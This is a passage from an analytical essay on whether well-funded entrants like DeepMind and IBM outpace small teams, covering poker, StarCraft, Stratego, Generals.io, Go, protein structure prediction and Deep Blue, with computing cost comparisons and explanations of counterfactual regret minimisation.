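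Almost all of this evidence comes from people who run or promote FROs. Nobody has given similar sums to comparable university groups and measured the difference. Convergent also picks problems that it thinks existing institutions would handle badly. Sam Rodriques, who developed the idea with Marblestone, calls the model "still an experiment". If the delay that Azoulay and colleagues found applies here, many FROs are too young to judge.

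Governments have started to fund similar organisations. In April 2026, Convergent Research (2026) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched one FRO to map connections in living brains and another to build tools for ecology. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced a pilot worth up to $1 billion for independent research organisations. The NSF intends to fund seven teams developing scientific instruments in the first round of its X-Labs programme, and another NSF call covers AI for physical systems. These programmes are too new to show whether public money can reproduce what DeepMind did.

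### What a fast team leaves out

AlQuraishi thought it would be a mistake to model all of science on DeepMind. He thought its methods were very good for answering questions but not for working out what to ask, which he saw as the interesting part of most biology. Protein structure prediction was unusual because the question had been clear for decades.

AlQuraishi also worried about ideas that nobody would now explore. If DeepMind had taken ten years over AlphaFold instead of four, he argued, several laboratories would have developed and published parts of the solution, along with other ideas that might have helped with different problems. Once one team has solved a problem, it is hard to publish a second way of solving it. Outsiders also see only the final design, even though DeepMind may have learned a lot from the designs it dropped. He still preferred having AlphaFold 2 to having those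 other ideas.

James Evans, who co-wrote the original team-size study, instead advised funders in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* to back many small and largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. Protein prediction was organized in close to this way before 2018, and researchers produced good ideas but were slow to combine them.

Small groups and integrated teams may therefore be good at different stages of the same work. Wu and colleagues found that successful research by small teams often becomes the basis for later success by large ones. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 1 fit that pattern, since both built on academic methods. If the pattern is general, an entrant with a well-organised team will move fastest in a field where small groups have already published good ideas that nobody has combined. In a field without such ideas, the team would first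 have to find them, and there is much less evidence that its way of working would help with that.

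## Do poker and StarCraft fit the claim?

In Go and protein structure, academic groups published good ideas and DeepMind combined them. Poker researchers combined ideas themselves. Two people at Carnegie Mellon University built the first program to beat top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, before any industrial team had entered the field. StarCraft is closer to Go, since hobbyists and students wrote most of the programs until technology companies arrived.

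### Poker before 2017

Poker is hard for a computer because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a bet therefore depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards, whereas a good chess move is good however often a player makes it. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold.

The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group cites Darse Billings's 1995 master's dissertation for its reasons for studying poker. At Carnegie Mellon, Tuomas Sandholm had a group working on the game by about 2003. A yearly competition between poker programs began in 2006. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* lists five entrants, including an Alberta team of eleven people. AAAI, the association that hosted the second contest, announced 28 teams from 10 countries. Hobbyists also did well. In results published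 by the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2010), two individuals with no listed university won the two-player events with fixed bet sizes, while Carnegie Mellon and Alberta won the two-player events without a betting limit.

Programs mastered limit hold'em, the fixed-bet game, first. McCloskey's *U Alberta Researchers Pit AI Program Against Card Sharks* (2007) described a $50,000 match between Alberta's program Polaris and two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Polaris beat a team of professionals the following year. In 2015 Alberta's Cepheus essentially solved the two-player version, by which its developers meant that someone could play perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years and still not be sure of being ahead. One professor, two doctoral students and a Finnish software developer built Cepheus, according to the University of Alberta's *poker playing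 program knows when to fold em* (2015). But they had plenty of computing. Tammelin's *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that they used 4,800 processors for 68 days, or nearly 8 million processor-hours.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Cepheus used a version of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which members of the Alberta group had published in 2007. The method searches for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. In any two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

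CFR approaches the equilibrium through self-play:

1. The program starts with a random strategy and plays a hand against a copy of itself.
2. It then goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows the copy's strategy.
3. For each action, it keeps a running total called the *regret*, and adds the difference between what the action would have earned and what the current strategy earns on average.
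4. The next time it reaches that decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals.
5. It repeats this over a huge number of hands. The average of all the strategies it has used gets closer and closer to a Nash equilibrium.

In symbols, if action $a$ would have earned $v_t(a)$ in round $t$ and the strategy earned $\bar v_t$ on average, then

$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v_t(a)-\bar v_t\big),\qquad P_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),0)}$$

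where $P_{T+1}(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in the next round. Suppose a program calls half the time and raises half the time, and that calling would earn $50 and raising $100. The average is $75, so the regrets are −25 and +25, and next time the program always raises. The copy then learns to punish constant raising, the regret for raising falls, and calling comes back into the mix.

No-limit hold'em was too large for this. The two-player game has over $10^{160}$ decision points, comparable to Go, while the limit game has about $10^{14}$. Researchers therefore used *abstraction*, which meant grouping similar hands together, allowing only a few bet sizes, solving the smaller game, and rounding an opponent's real bets to the nearest size in it. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested four abstraction-based programs from the yearly competition, including leading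 ones from 2016, against an opponent designed to exploit them. All four lost more than four times as much as a player who folded every hand. These flaws had largely gone unnoticed in the competition because programs with similar weaknesses were playing each other.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable, and a player who always folds loses 750. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91.

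### DeepStack and Libratus

Two university groups independently solved the problem within weeks of each other. Both stopped relying on a strategy computed entirely in advance and had their programs work out a more detailed one during the hand.

DeepStack came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. Before each action, it solves a small game that starts from the current situation and usually runs to the end of the betting round. A neural network estimates what every possible hand would be worth at that point. To train the network for one stage of the game, Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random poker situations and solved them on a research cluster in Quebec, which took over 175 core-years. They also used half a GPU-year for an earlier stage. During a match, DeepStack ran on a single gaming graphics card.

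In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. The organisers asked each for 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. DeepStack won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. It beat 10 of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin, including Laak, who had played Polaris nine years earlier. The result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because only the top three players won money, with a first prize of 5,000 Canadian dollars. DeepStack's rivals Brown and Sandholm also made the fair objection, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

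Noam Brown, a doctoral student, and Sandholm had built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon. It has three parts. The first uses a form of CFR to compute a "blueprint" in advance, which is a strategy for a simplified version of the game. In the last betting round, for example, the simplified version sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. The second part takes over in the third of the four betting rounds, or earlier if little of the hand is left to play. It solves the rest of the hand in detail, using the opponent's exact bets, and is designed to avoid giving the opponent a better result than the blueprint would have allowed. Overnight during the match, the third part identified early bets that the opponents made often and the blueprint covered poorly, and computed responses to three of them for the next day.

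Libratus played four specialists over 20 days and 120,000 hands in January 2017. The four shared $200,000, most of it divided according to how well they did. Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them individually. This was a much stronger test than DeepStack's because the opponents were better suited to the game, had more at stake, and had weeks to look for weaknesses.

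Progress was also fast for a field that no industrial team had entered. Carnegie Mellon's programs went from losing by 91 to winning by 147 in about two years, though against a different human team. Nobody has published a long-run trend for no-limit poker, so there is no estimate of how many years ahead of trend this was. But Libratus beat the group's previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by 63, while Baby Tartanian8 had won the 2016 competition by beating the next two entrants by only 12 and 24.

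Almost all of that lead came from solving hands during play. When Brown and Sandholm had Libratus play from its blueprint alone, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8, which is within the margin of error. The blueprint, which had been computed on a supercomputer, was therefore not measurably better than the strategy they already had. It still mattered, because Libratus used it to estimate what each hand was worth when solving hands during play.

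### How much computing Libratus used

Accounts of the computing used differ by a factor of eight. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for a talk on his thesis, Brown gives 3 million core-hours for training, worth about $100,000. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives around 15 million core-hours. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017) gives 19 million, and Communications of the ACM gives about 25 million, including play and the overnight work.

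The figures probably cover different things. During the match, Libratus used about 600 of the supercomputer's nodes, with 28 cores each. Running them around the clock for 20 days would use about 8 million core-hours, which could account for the gap between the two highest figures. Brown's number may cover only the final blueprint, without earlier trials. At his price of about 3.3 cents per core-hour, 15 million core-hours would cost $500,000 and 25 million would cost over $800,000.

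Even $100,000 is about three times the estimate for training AlphaGo's first networks, though that estimate leaves out AlphaGo's self-play games. Brown and Sandholm did not have to pay, because the supercomputer, Bridges, was free to use for open research. It was built with a $17.2 million award from the US National Science Foundation. One of the centre's specialists also worked intensively with them to make their code run faster. A hobbyist could not have counted on free supercomputer time or a specialist's help.

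### Pluribus

Two years later, the same two researchers, Brown and Sandholm, needed very little computing for a harder game. Their program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em, where the guarantee behind a Nash equilibrium no longer holds. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server. Those 12,400 core-hours would cost about $144 at the discounted rates cloud companies charge for spare capacity.

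| Program | Authors | Opponents | Hands | Margin | Computing before the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 10 | 33 professionals, two-player | 44,852 | 486 | about 1.5 million core-hours, half a GPU-year |
| Libratus | 2 | 4 specialists, two-player | 120,000 | 147 | 3 million core-hours or more |
| Pluribus | 2 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 12,400 core-hours |

The margins are not comparable because the formats and opponents differ. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Pluribus's margin of 48 has a standard error of 25, so it is barely statistically significant. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played one human at a time, and two well-known professionals lost by 40 and 25. Facebook AI (2019) later added a third, Linus Loeliger, whom many regard as the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost by 5, with a standard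 error of 10, which is effectively a draw.

The reduction in computing came mainly from search. Libratus always solved a hand to the end, which takes far too long with six players. Pluribus looks only a few moves ahead. To estimate what happens next, it assumes that each player can then choose among four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A lopsided strategy does badly under this assumption, because opponents can switch to whichever of the four works best against it. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm estimate that looking only part of the way ahead reduced the necessary computing and memory by a factor of at least 100,000, and they suspect that changes to CFR made self-play about six times faster.

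One of those changes was to give later rounds of self-play more weight. Brown's slides illustrate the problem with a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. A program that starts by choosing at random does so badly on average that the first two actions both build up enormous regrets, and it then takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the better one. If each round is weighted by its number, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first, it takes 970 rounds. The gain in real poker was only about threefold.

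Pluribus needed about 240 times fewer core-hours than Libratus by Brown's figure, and 1,200 times fewer by Carnegie Mellon's. A thousandfold is fair as a round number, but it overstates how cheap the research was. The $144 covers only the final run, and most of the program's code came from 16 years of work in Sandholm's laboratory. Facebook employed Brown by then and paid the players, but the blueprint was computed on a single server in the Bridges supercomputer.

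### What poker does to the claim

The headcount version of the claim fits the evidence worst. Teams of two and ten people achieved in poker what took a team of twenty in Go, and the team of two won the more convincing match. Poker may not count as neglected, since it had two strong university groups and a yearly competition. If so, a field can advance rapidly without having been neglected first.

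The computing version of the claim is partly right. Libratus relied on Bridges, a public machine that few private budgets could have matched, so public computing took the place of corporate money. Yet DeepStack needed perhaps a tenth as much computing, if Carnegie Mellon's figure for Libratus is right, and Pluribus needed almost none. Libratus needed the large machine because nobody had yet invented more efficient search methods. Brown and Sandholm may have found those methods sooner because they could experiment on Bridges, but there is no way to check.

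The organisation version of the claim fits better than one might expect for work done at a university. Sandholm's laboratory improved the same line of programs for well over a decade, so the code and the expertise remained after individual students left. AlQuraishi found that academic work on proteins lacked this continuity, but here a university laboratory provided it.

### StarCraft before AlphaStar

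In StarCraft, players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time, and they can see only the map near their own units. Volunteers wrote a free interface that let outside programs play the original game, and AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in games, held a yearly bot competition from 2010. A student tournament started a year later. Most bots followed hand-written rules for what to build and when to attack, and used some search to manage battles.

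These bots were far below professional level. In 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four of them in a row. One was CherryPi, from Facebook, the first big company to compete. It had come sixth out of 28 at AIIDE that year, while bots by lone hobbyists took the top three places. In 2018, however, a team from Samsung won and Facebook came second.

StarCraft II had even less of a research record. In August 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released tools for research on it. DeepMind's first programs could not win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent. Sixteen months later, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz 5–0.

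### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind began by training a neural network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth. In the version described in DeepMind's 2019 paper, imitation alone made the network better than about 84 percent of ranked human players.

The rest came from a form of self-play. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat old ones as it learns to beat new ones. DeepMind ran a "league" in which the main agents also played against saved copies of earlier agents. It added "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others, so that the main agents would have to fix them. Training the league took about $3 million of computing at rental prices.

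In 2019 the finished agents played anonymously on Blizzard's European server. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. Imitation had taken AlphaStar most of the way up the ranking, but the gap between good amateurs and professionals lies in the part that remained.

### Was it a fair contest?

Players disputed the 5–0 result as soon as DeepMind announced it in January 2019. A human sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. The version that beat Komincz received everything visible to its units across the whole map at once. Komincz won a live game against a new version that had to use a camera, though that version had also had less training.

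The other complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. In battles it briefly issued commands at rates that no human could match with the same accuracy, and it won some fights by controlling many units in different places at once. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar issued fewer commands per minute than Komincz on average, about 280 against 390. But the average is the wrong measure, because it hides those bursts and because many of a professional's clicks are redundant, whereas AlphaStar's were precise.

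DeepMind addressed both complaints in the version that reached Grandmaster, which used a camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. These limits seem reasonable, but anonymous games on a public server are a poor substitute for a match. Opponents had little chance to study how AlphaStar played, whereas Libratus faced the same four specialists for 20 days. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs as they gained experience against them, and suggest that this is because the training methods, unlike CFR, do not guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

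AlphaStar also never played a fair series against the best player in the world before DeepMind ended the project. Joona Sotala, the 2018 world champion, lost to it in informal games at a Blizzard convention in November 2019, but he was not using his own equipment. The evidence supports only the claim that AlphaStar was as good as strong professionals.

Even with that lower estimate, StarCraft fits the investment claim well. Bots had stayed well below professional level through years of competitions, and a team with 42 named authors reached that level within about two years of starting. Recorded games alone do not explain this, since Blizzard had released large collections of them to all researchers. But nobody can say how many years ahead of trend AlphaStar was, because the older bots played a different game and there is no common rating for comparing them with AlphaStar. StarCraft also has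 no counterpart to Pluribus to show whether a better method could have replaced most of the computing.

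## What have small teams achieved on modest budgets?

Stratego, unlike StarCraft, has a later and much cheaper program to compare with the industrial one. DeepMind used millions of dollars' worth of computing on DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best human players. Six university researchers then trained a program that surpassed those players, in a run that cost a few thousand dollars.

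When a small team is the first to reach a new level of performance, that is direct evidence against the claim that progress on such problems requires a large entrant. Repeating a known result on a small budget is much weaker evidence, because the large entrant may have been the one who found out how to do it.

### Backgammon

The earliest result of this kind is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It played against itself to train a neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning. After every move, training shifted the network's estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. After 1.5 million training games, TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

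IBM was a rich company, but it put one person on its backgammon program. The program learned through self-play, a method that did not transfer easily. Dice rolls create new positions even when the program always picks the move it rates highest, so self-play covers backgammon well. Researchers who tried similar training in Go had little success for two decades.

### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn what an opposing piece is only when it fights. There are over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a player in Texas hold'em. The search methods behind DeepStack and Libratus track every hand an opponent might have, so they don't work for Stratego.

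*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2026) describes a program named Ataraxos. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. If the two were equally good, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in about one match out of 3,900. At the 2025 world championship, it played 40 more games against attendees and lost two.

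The main difficulty was making self-play stable, since a program that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles. CFR avoids this by averaging its past strategies, and AlphaStar did so with its league of saved agents. Ataraxos plays only against its current self, but two penalties limit how its strategy changes. One keeps each new strategy close to the previous one. The other pulls the strategy toward a fixed, nearly random one, so that the program doesn't commit to a narrow style too early. For a single decision, the rule is

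$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\alpha}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\alpha)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, $\rho$ is the random strategy, $q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull toward randomness. Suppose a program chooses equally between two moves, one of which is worth 1 point more, and $\eta$ is 1. With no pull, the better move's probability rises to 73 percent after one step and approaches 100 percent if the steps continue. With $\alpha$ at 1, it rises to 62 percent and eventually settles at 73.

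Sokota and colleagues' central idea was to reduce $\eta$ and $\alpha$ together during training. Large steps are safe early on because the pull is strong, and the steps are small by the time the pull is weak. The program stayed mediocre when they weakened the pull too slowly, but when they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

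During a match, Ataraxos also searches. A second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out each candidate move from many such predictions, up to 40 turns ahead, and applies the update rule once more to the current decision. This takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics chip and adds about 120 Elo points. DeepNash had essentially no search. But search was not the main reason for Ataraxos's strength, at least in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. There the network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer by 26 to 21 with 3 draws.

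### Why it was so much cheaper than DeepNash

The final run used 16 H100s (Nvidia chips released in 2022) for a week, plus four more for four days to train the network that guesses pieces. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000. DeepMind had published how many chips it used for DeepNash but not for how long, so Sokota's team asked the DeepNash paper's corresponding author, who remembered two to three months. At 2025 rental prices, that would cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

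Ataraxos used about 3,100 chip-hours, while DeepNash used 1.5 to 2.2 million, or 500 to 700 times as many. Newer chips explain only part of this difference. By the makers' figures, an H100 can do about eight times as much arithmetic per second as the type of chip DeepNash used, which leaves a gap of roughly 60 to 90 times. Better learning accounts for most of that gap, since Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games and DeepNash needed 5.5 billion, or 34 times as many.

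The rest probably came from engineering. Sokota and colleagues wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on graphics chips and handles millions of moves per second. They also trained the network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, made the program stronger.

The $8,000 covers only the final run, and the time of six researchers must have cost far more. New York University provided the computing, and public money, including grants from the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation, paid for much of the work. But the $3 million to $4.5 million figure for DeepNash also excludes salaries, for a team with 34 named authors.

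The comparison comes from DeepNash's competitors, and the two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match, but DeepMind replied that the DeepNash code no longer works. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022, but most strong players had moved elsewhere by then, and the site's final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. The programs faced different opponents at the 2023 and 2025 championships, but the gap between 19–9 and 38–2 is so large that Ataraxos is very probably stronger.

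DeepMind had the staff, the chips and the organisation, and a three-time world champion, Vincent de Boer, co-authored DeepNash. But DeepMind lacked a better learning method. DeepNash was a well-funded entry that improved its field but left the work unfinished, which counts against every version of the investment claim.

Sokota and colleagues also used the same approach to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game. For two-player Hanabi, they needed about a hundredth of the computation used to set the previous record.

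### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game similar to StarCraft but much simpler. Players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only the squares next to their own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days on four GPUs training a program to play it. That is about 670 GPU-hours, or around $2,000 at the prices Sokota and colleagues paid.

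The program learned entirely by self-play and was rewarded only for winning. Two beginners moving at random almost never capture each other's bases, so at first there would have been almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started the bases two to six squares apart and moved them farther apart as the program improved. They also took two techniques from Ataraxos. They trained only on the most informative moves, which halved the time for each round, and they played with an average of the network's recent versions instead of the latest one, which still added 32 Elo points late in training.

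Over two months on the game's public ladder, the program came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another player, one of the two highest-rated humans, by 32 to 18. The first score leaves little doubt, but the second is only just statistically significant. Unlike with AlphaStar, speed was not an issue, because each player gets one move every half second. The program also came first under every rating method that Straka and colleagues tried, although the method that gave most weight to recent games left a 25 percent chance that another player was as good.

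The Generals.io result is weaker evidence about the investment claim than Ataraxos is. Generals.io has an active community of several thousand players, and no large company had tried to master it, so the standard of human play may be well below that in Go or StarCraft. The best program before 2025 followed hand-written rules. In 2025 Straka and Schmid trained a program that reached the top 25, and a year later they had the strongest player on the site. This looks like the rapid progress one expects in a neglected field, but it did not require a big team or budget.

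### Cheap repeats in Go

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained the Go program KataGo when Go programs had already been superhuman for two years. He used at most 28 V100 graphics chips for 19 days (Wu 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Facebook had used 2,000 chips of the same type for about two weeks to train ELF OpenGo, its own copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. KataGo played three 400-game matches against ELF and won between 60 and 64 percent of the games in each.

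| | KataGo | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.4 GPU-years | 74 GPU-years |
| Price at $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour | $31,000 to $37,000 | $1.6m to $1.9m |

Much of this fifty-fold difference comes from Wu's improvements to the method, and none of it from cheaper hardware, because both programs trained on the same type of chip. A program normally learns to judge positions only from who won each game. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board at the end. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, training can directly correct its prediction for that corner. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

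Another improvement was to search deeply on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest. The network learns which moves to play from the deep searches, and the quick ones let the program finish more games, which helps the network learn to judge positions. Wu removed six sets of improvements one at a time, and their effects multiply to a factor of about nine. He suspects the true figure is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when he stopped these shorter tests. Differences in software probably account for some of the remaining gap. ELF may also be easy to beat on efficiency, since Facebook aimed to reproduce AlphaZero, not to do it efficiently.

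Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo was later trained for a further week, on the same 28 chips, on a problem from a 1713 collection that many players consider the hardest Go problem ever composed. Earlier programs had almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. KataGo found most of the surprising moves that humans had discovered and proposed three new ones, which change the expected result from a win for Black to a narrow win for White. A low-budget replication can therefore become the basis for a new result, though people had not fully checked these moves when Jane Street published them.

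In 2026 Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, built an AlphaGo-style program during a sabbatical, with a $10,000 computing grant. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that the program won 77 percent of 104 games against the latest stable version of KataGo, which is far stronger than the one Wu trained in 19 days. If both programs played under equal conditions, that is a lead of about 210 Elo points, or nearly one stone, though with so few games the lead could easily be anywhere from 140 to 300 points. The result also depends heavily on how much search each side is allowed. Training took about 3,000 GPU-hours, a figure Jang calls preliminary.

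Jang described the experiments he wanted, and Anthropic's model Claude coded them, ran them and plotted the results. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, he said that the models were very good at tuning a program toward a fixed target but poor at choosing the next experiment or noticing that a line of research had become a dead end. He often had to ask the right question before they found a bug. He was using models from early 2026, and thought that stronger ones might not have these problems.

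Jang gives AI coding too much of the credit for the fall from a whole DeepMind team and millions of dollars to a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Wu had already brought the cost down to tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 without AI coding, and Jang had KataGo's published methods to work from. According to the AutoGo website, the program is based on AlphaGo and borrows ideas from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Jang also advises others to begin with games by experts or by KataGo, since learning from scratch is harder. A program that starts with KataGo's games benefits from KataGo's training without the cost of repeating it. AI coding clearly did save labour, because one person did in months what had once taken a team.

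### Open versions of AlphaFold

In protein structure prediction, small teams have repeated DeepMind's main result at low cost, but none reached it first. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than anything academics had entered in the 2020 prediction contest. Baker's group had worked from DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2's design, so RoseTTAFold was a repeat, though an unusually independent one.

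DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained network but not the code for training it. AlQuraishi's group, by then at Columbia University, and its partners wrote their own training code, OpenFold, and used it to train a network that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Other researchers could then change the design or retrain it on much less data, as the OpenFold team did. In November 2024, six months after DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's.

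These projects spent little on computing, but not all of them had small teams. The papers on RoseTTAFold and OpenFold each have more than 30 authors, about as many as the paper on AlphaFold 2. Many of the people on the RoseTTAFold paper were laboratory scientists who tried the model on their own proteins, and the OpenFold paper included people from companies such as Nvidia. Repeating AlphaFold 2 faithfully takes a training run of about the same size, which would cost roughly $34,000 by the earlier estimate, or perhaps several times that with less efficient code. The repeats saved money mainly on the search for a design, which was the expensive and uncertain part of DeepMind's work.

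### What the small teams inherited

A defender of the investment claim can reply that small teams succeed because of earlier investment by others. They use chips that have become cheaper, published methods, and the knowledge that the problem can be solved. This reply is mostly right for the teams that repeated earlier results in Go and protein prediction. Wu knew that self-play would produce a superhuman Go program if he ran it for long enough, which DeepMind could not be sure of in 2014.

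| Program | Named authors | Newer chips than the larger project? | Had anyone reached this level before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | 6 | yes | no |
| Generals.io program | 3 | no larger project | no |
| KataGo | 1 | no, compared with ELF OpenGo | yes |
| AutoGo | 1 | yes | yes |

Ataraxos had two of the three advantages. It used newer chips, but these account for only a factor of about eight in a gap of several hundred. On hardware as slow as DeepNash's, its run would have cost perhaps $60,000, which a university group could still have afforded. Ataraxos lacked the third advantage because nobody knew that a program could beat the best Stratego players. DeepNash had shown that self-play could produce a good player, but its very large budget had not been enough to produce a great one.

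Ataraxos's most important inheritance was published methods, which industrial researchers helped develop. Sokota was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced the update rule. His co-authors included Marc Lanctot of DeepMind, who also worked on DeepNash, and Noam Brown, who had built Libratus and Pluribus. Brown also helped write the 2024 paper behind the search method, as did David Wu of KataGo. Companies therefore paid for some of the thinking behind an $8,000 program, and nobody has worked out what that was worth.

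This weakens the case for small teams less than it might seem. Large laboratories could read the same papers, and Lanctot's employer could have used the update rule in a second attempt at Stratego. The rule appeared after DeepNash, so DeepMind may have tried a year or two too early. If so, DeepMind lacked an idea in 2022, and more engineers or chips would have helped only by making someone more likely to find it.

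The small teams also had relevant experience. Tesauro had written an earlier backgammon program, Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, and Sokota had spent years on games with hidden information. Experience may explain how a small team can do without a large budget, since people who know a problem well can skip many experiments that a new team would have to pay for.

These results don't show how likely a small team is to succeed. Ataraxos became known because it won, and nobody keeps a list of the groups that spent a few thousand dollars on a hard game and failed. Hobbyists had worked on Stratego for years before DeepMind did, and Ataraxos won at least 97 games out of 100 against each of the five programs in a standard benchmark. Small teams can clearly be the first to succeed, but most of those that worked on Stratego did not come close to Ataraxos's level.

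## Do entrants also jump ahead in well-funded fields?

If neglect explains the jump in Go, an entrant should gain much less in a field where many people have already worked hard. Chess is an unusually direct comparison because DeepMind used nearly the same program for both games. Weather forecasting is a harder test of the claim because governments had funded it for decades before small machine-learning teams entered the field.

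### Deep Blue

Programmers had worked on chess since the late 1940s, and by the 1980s companies were selling chess computers to the public. IBM entered by hiring people who already led the field. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon had been building chess machines since 1985. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that one of these machines, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988.

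IBM's Deep Blue team stayed small. *The Last Human Champion*, a 1996 magazine article by Chabris, describes three main developers, almost 25 person-years of work at IBM, and a $2.5 million supercomputer. *25 Years Ago Today* (AI Business) names five team members, including the manager. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) puts the cost of the eventual victory at about $5 million. DeepMind's twenty people put at most 40 person-years into the first AlphaGo, so the two projects were of similar size.

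Deep Blue's main advantage was its hardware. Hsu designed a chip that only searched chess positions, about two million a second. With 216 of these chips, Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. The team then increased the number of chips to 480, but spent most of its time working on how the machine judged positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

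The smooth record in chess can't show whether Deep Blue was a jump, because it doesn't include Deep Blue. The Swedish computer chess list rates programs on standard hardware. Its leader at the end of 1997 had a rating of 2,418, and no program on the list reached 2,800, roughly Kasparov's level, until 2004. If six games are enough to place Deep Blue level with Kasparov, it was about seven years ahead of home computers. Grace found that chess programs gained 30 to 60 points per doubling of computing, so a lead of 380 points would take between 80 and 6,500 times as much computing. Deep Blue's 480 purpose-built chips could plausibly have supplied that.

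Deep Blue looks much less sudden when compared with its own predecessors. The same people had been building grandmaster-level machines for almost a decade, and Chabris reports that a program on a personal computer beat one of those machines in 1995. IBM's money bought early access to a level of play that cheaper machines reached anyway. Alterio notes that by 2007 the home version of a program that had beaten Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, sold for $137.50.

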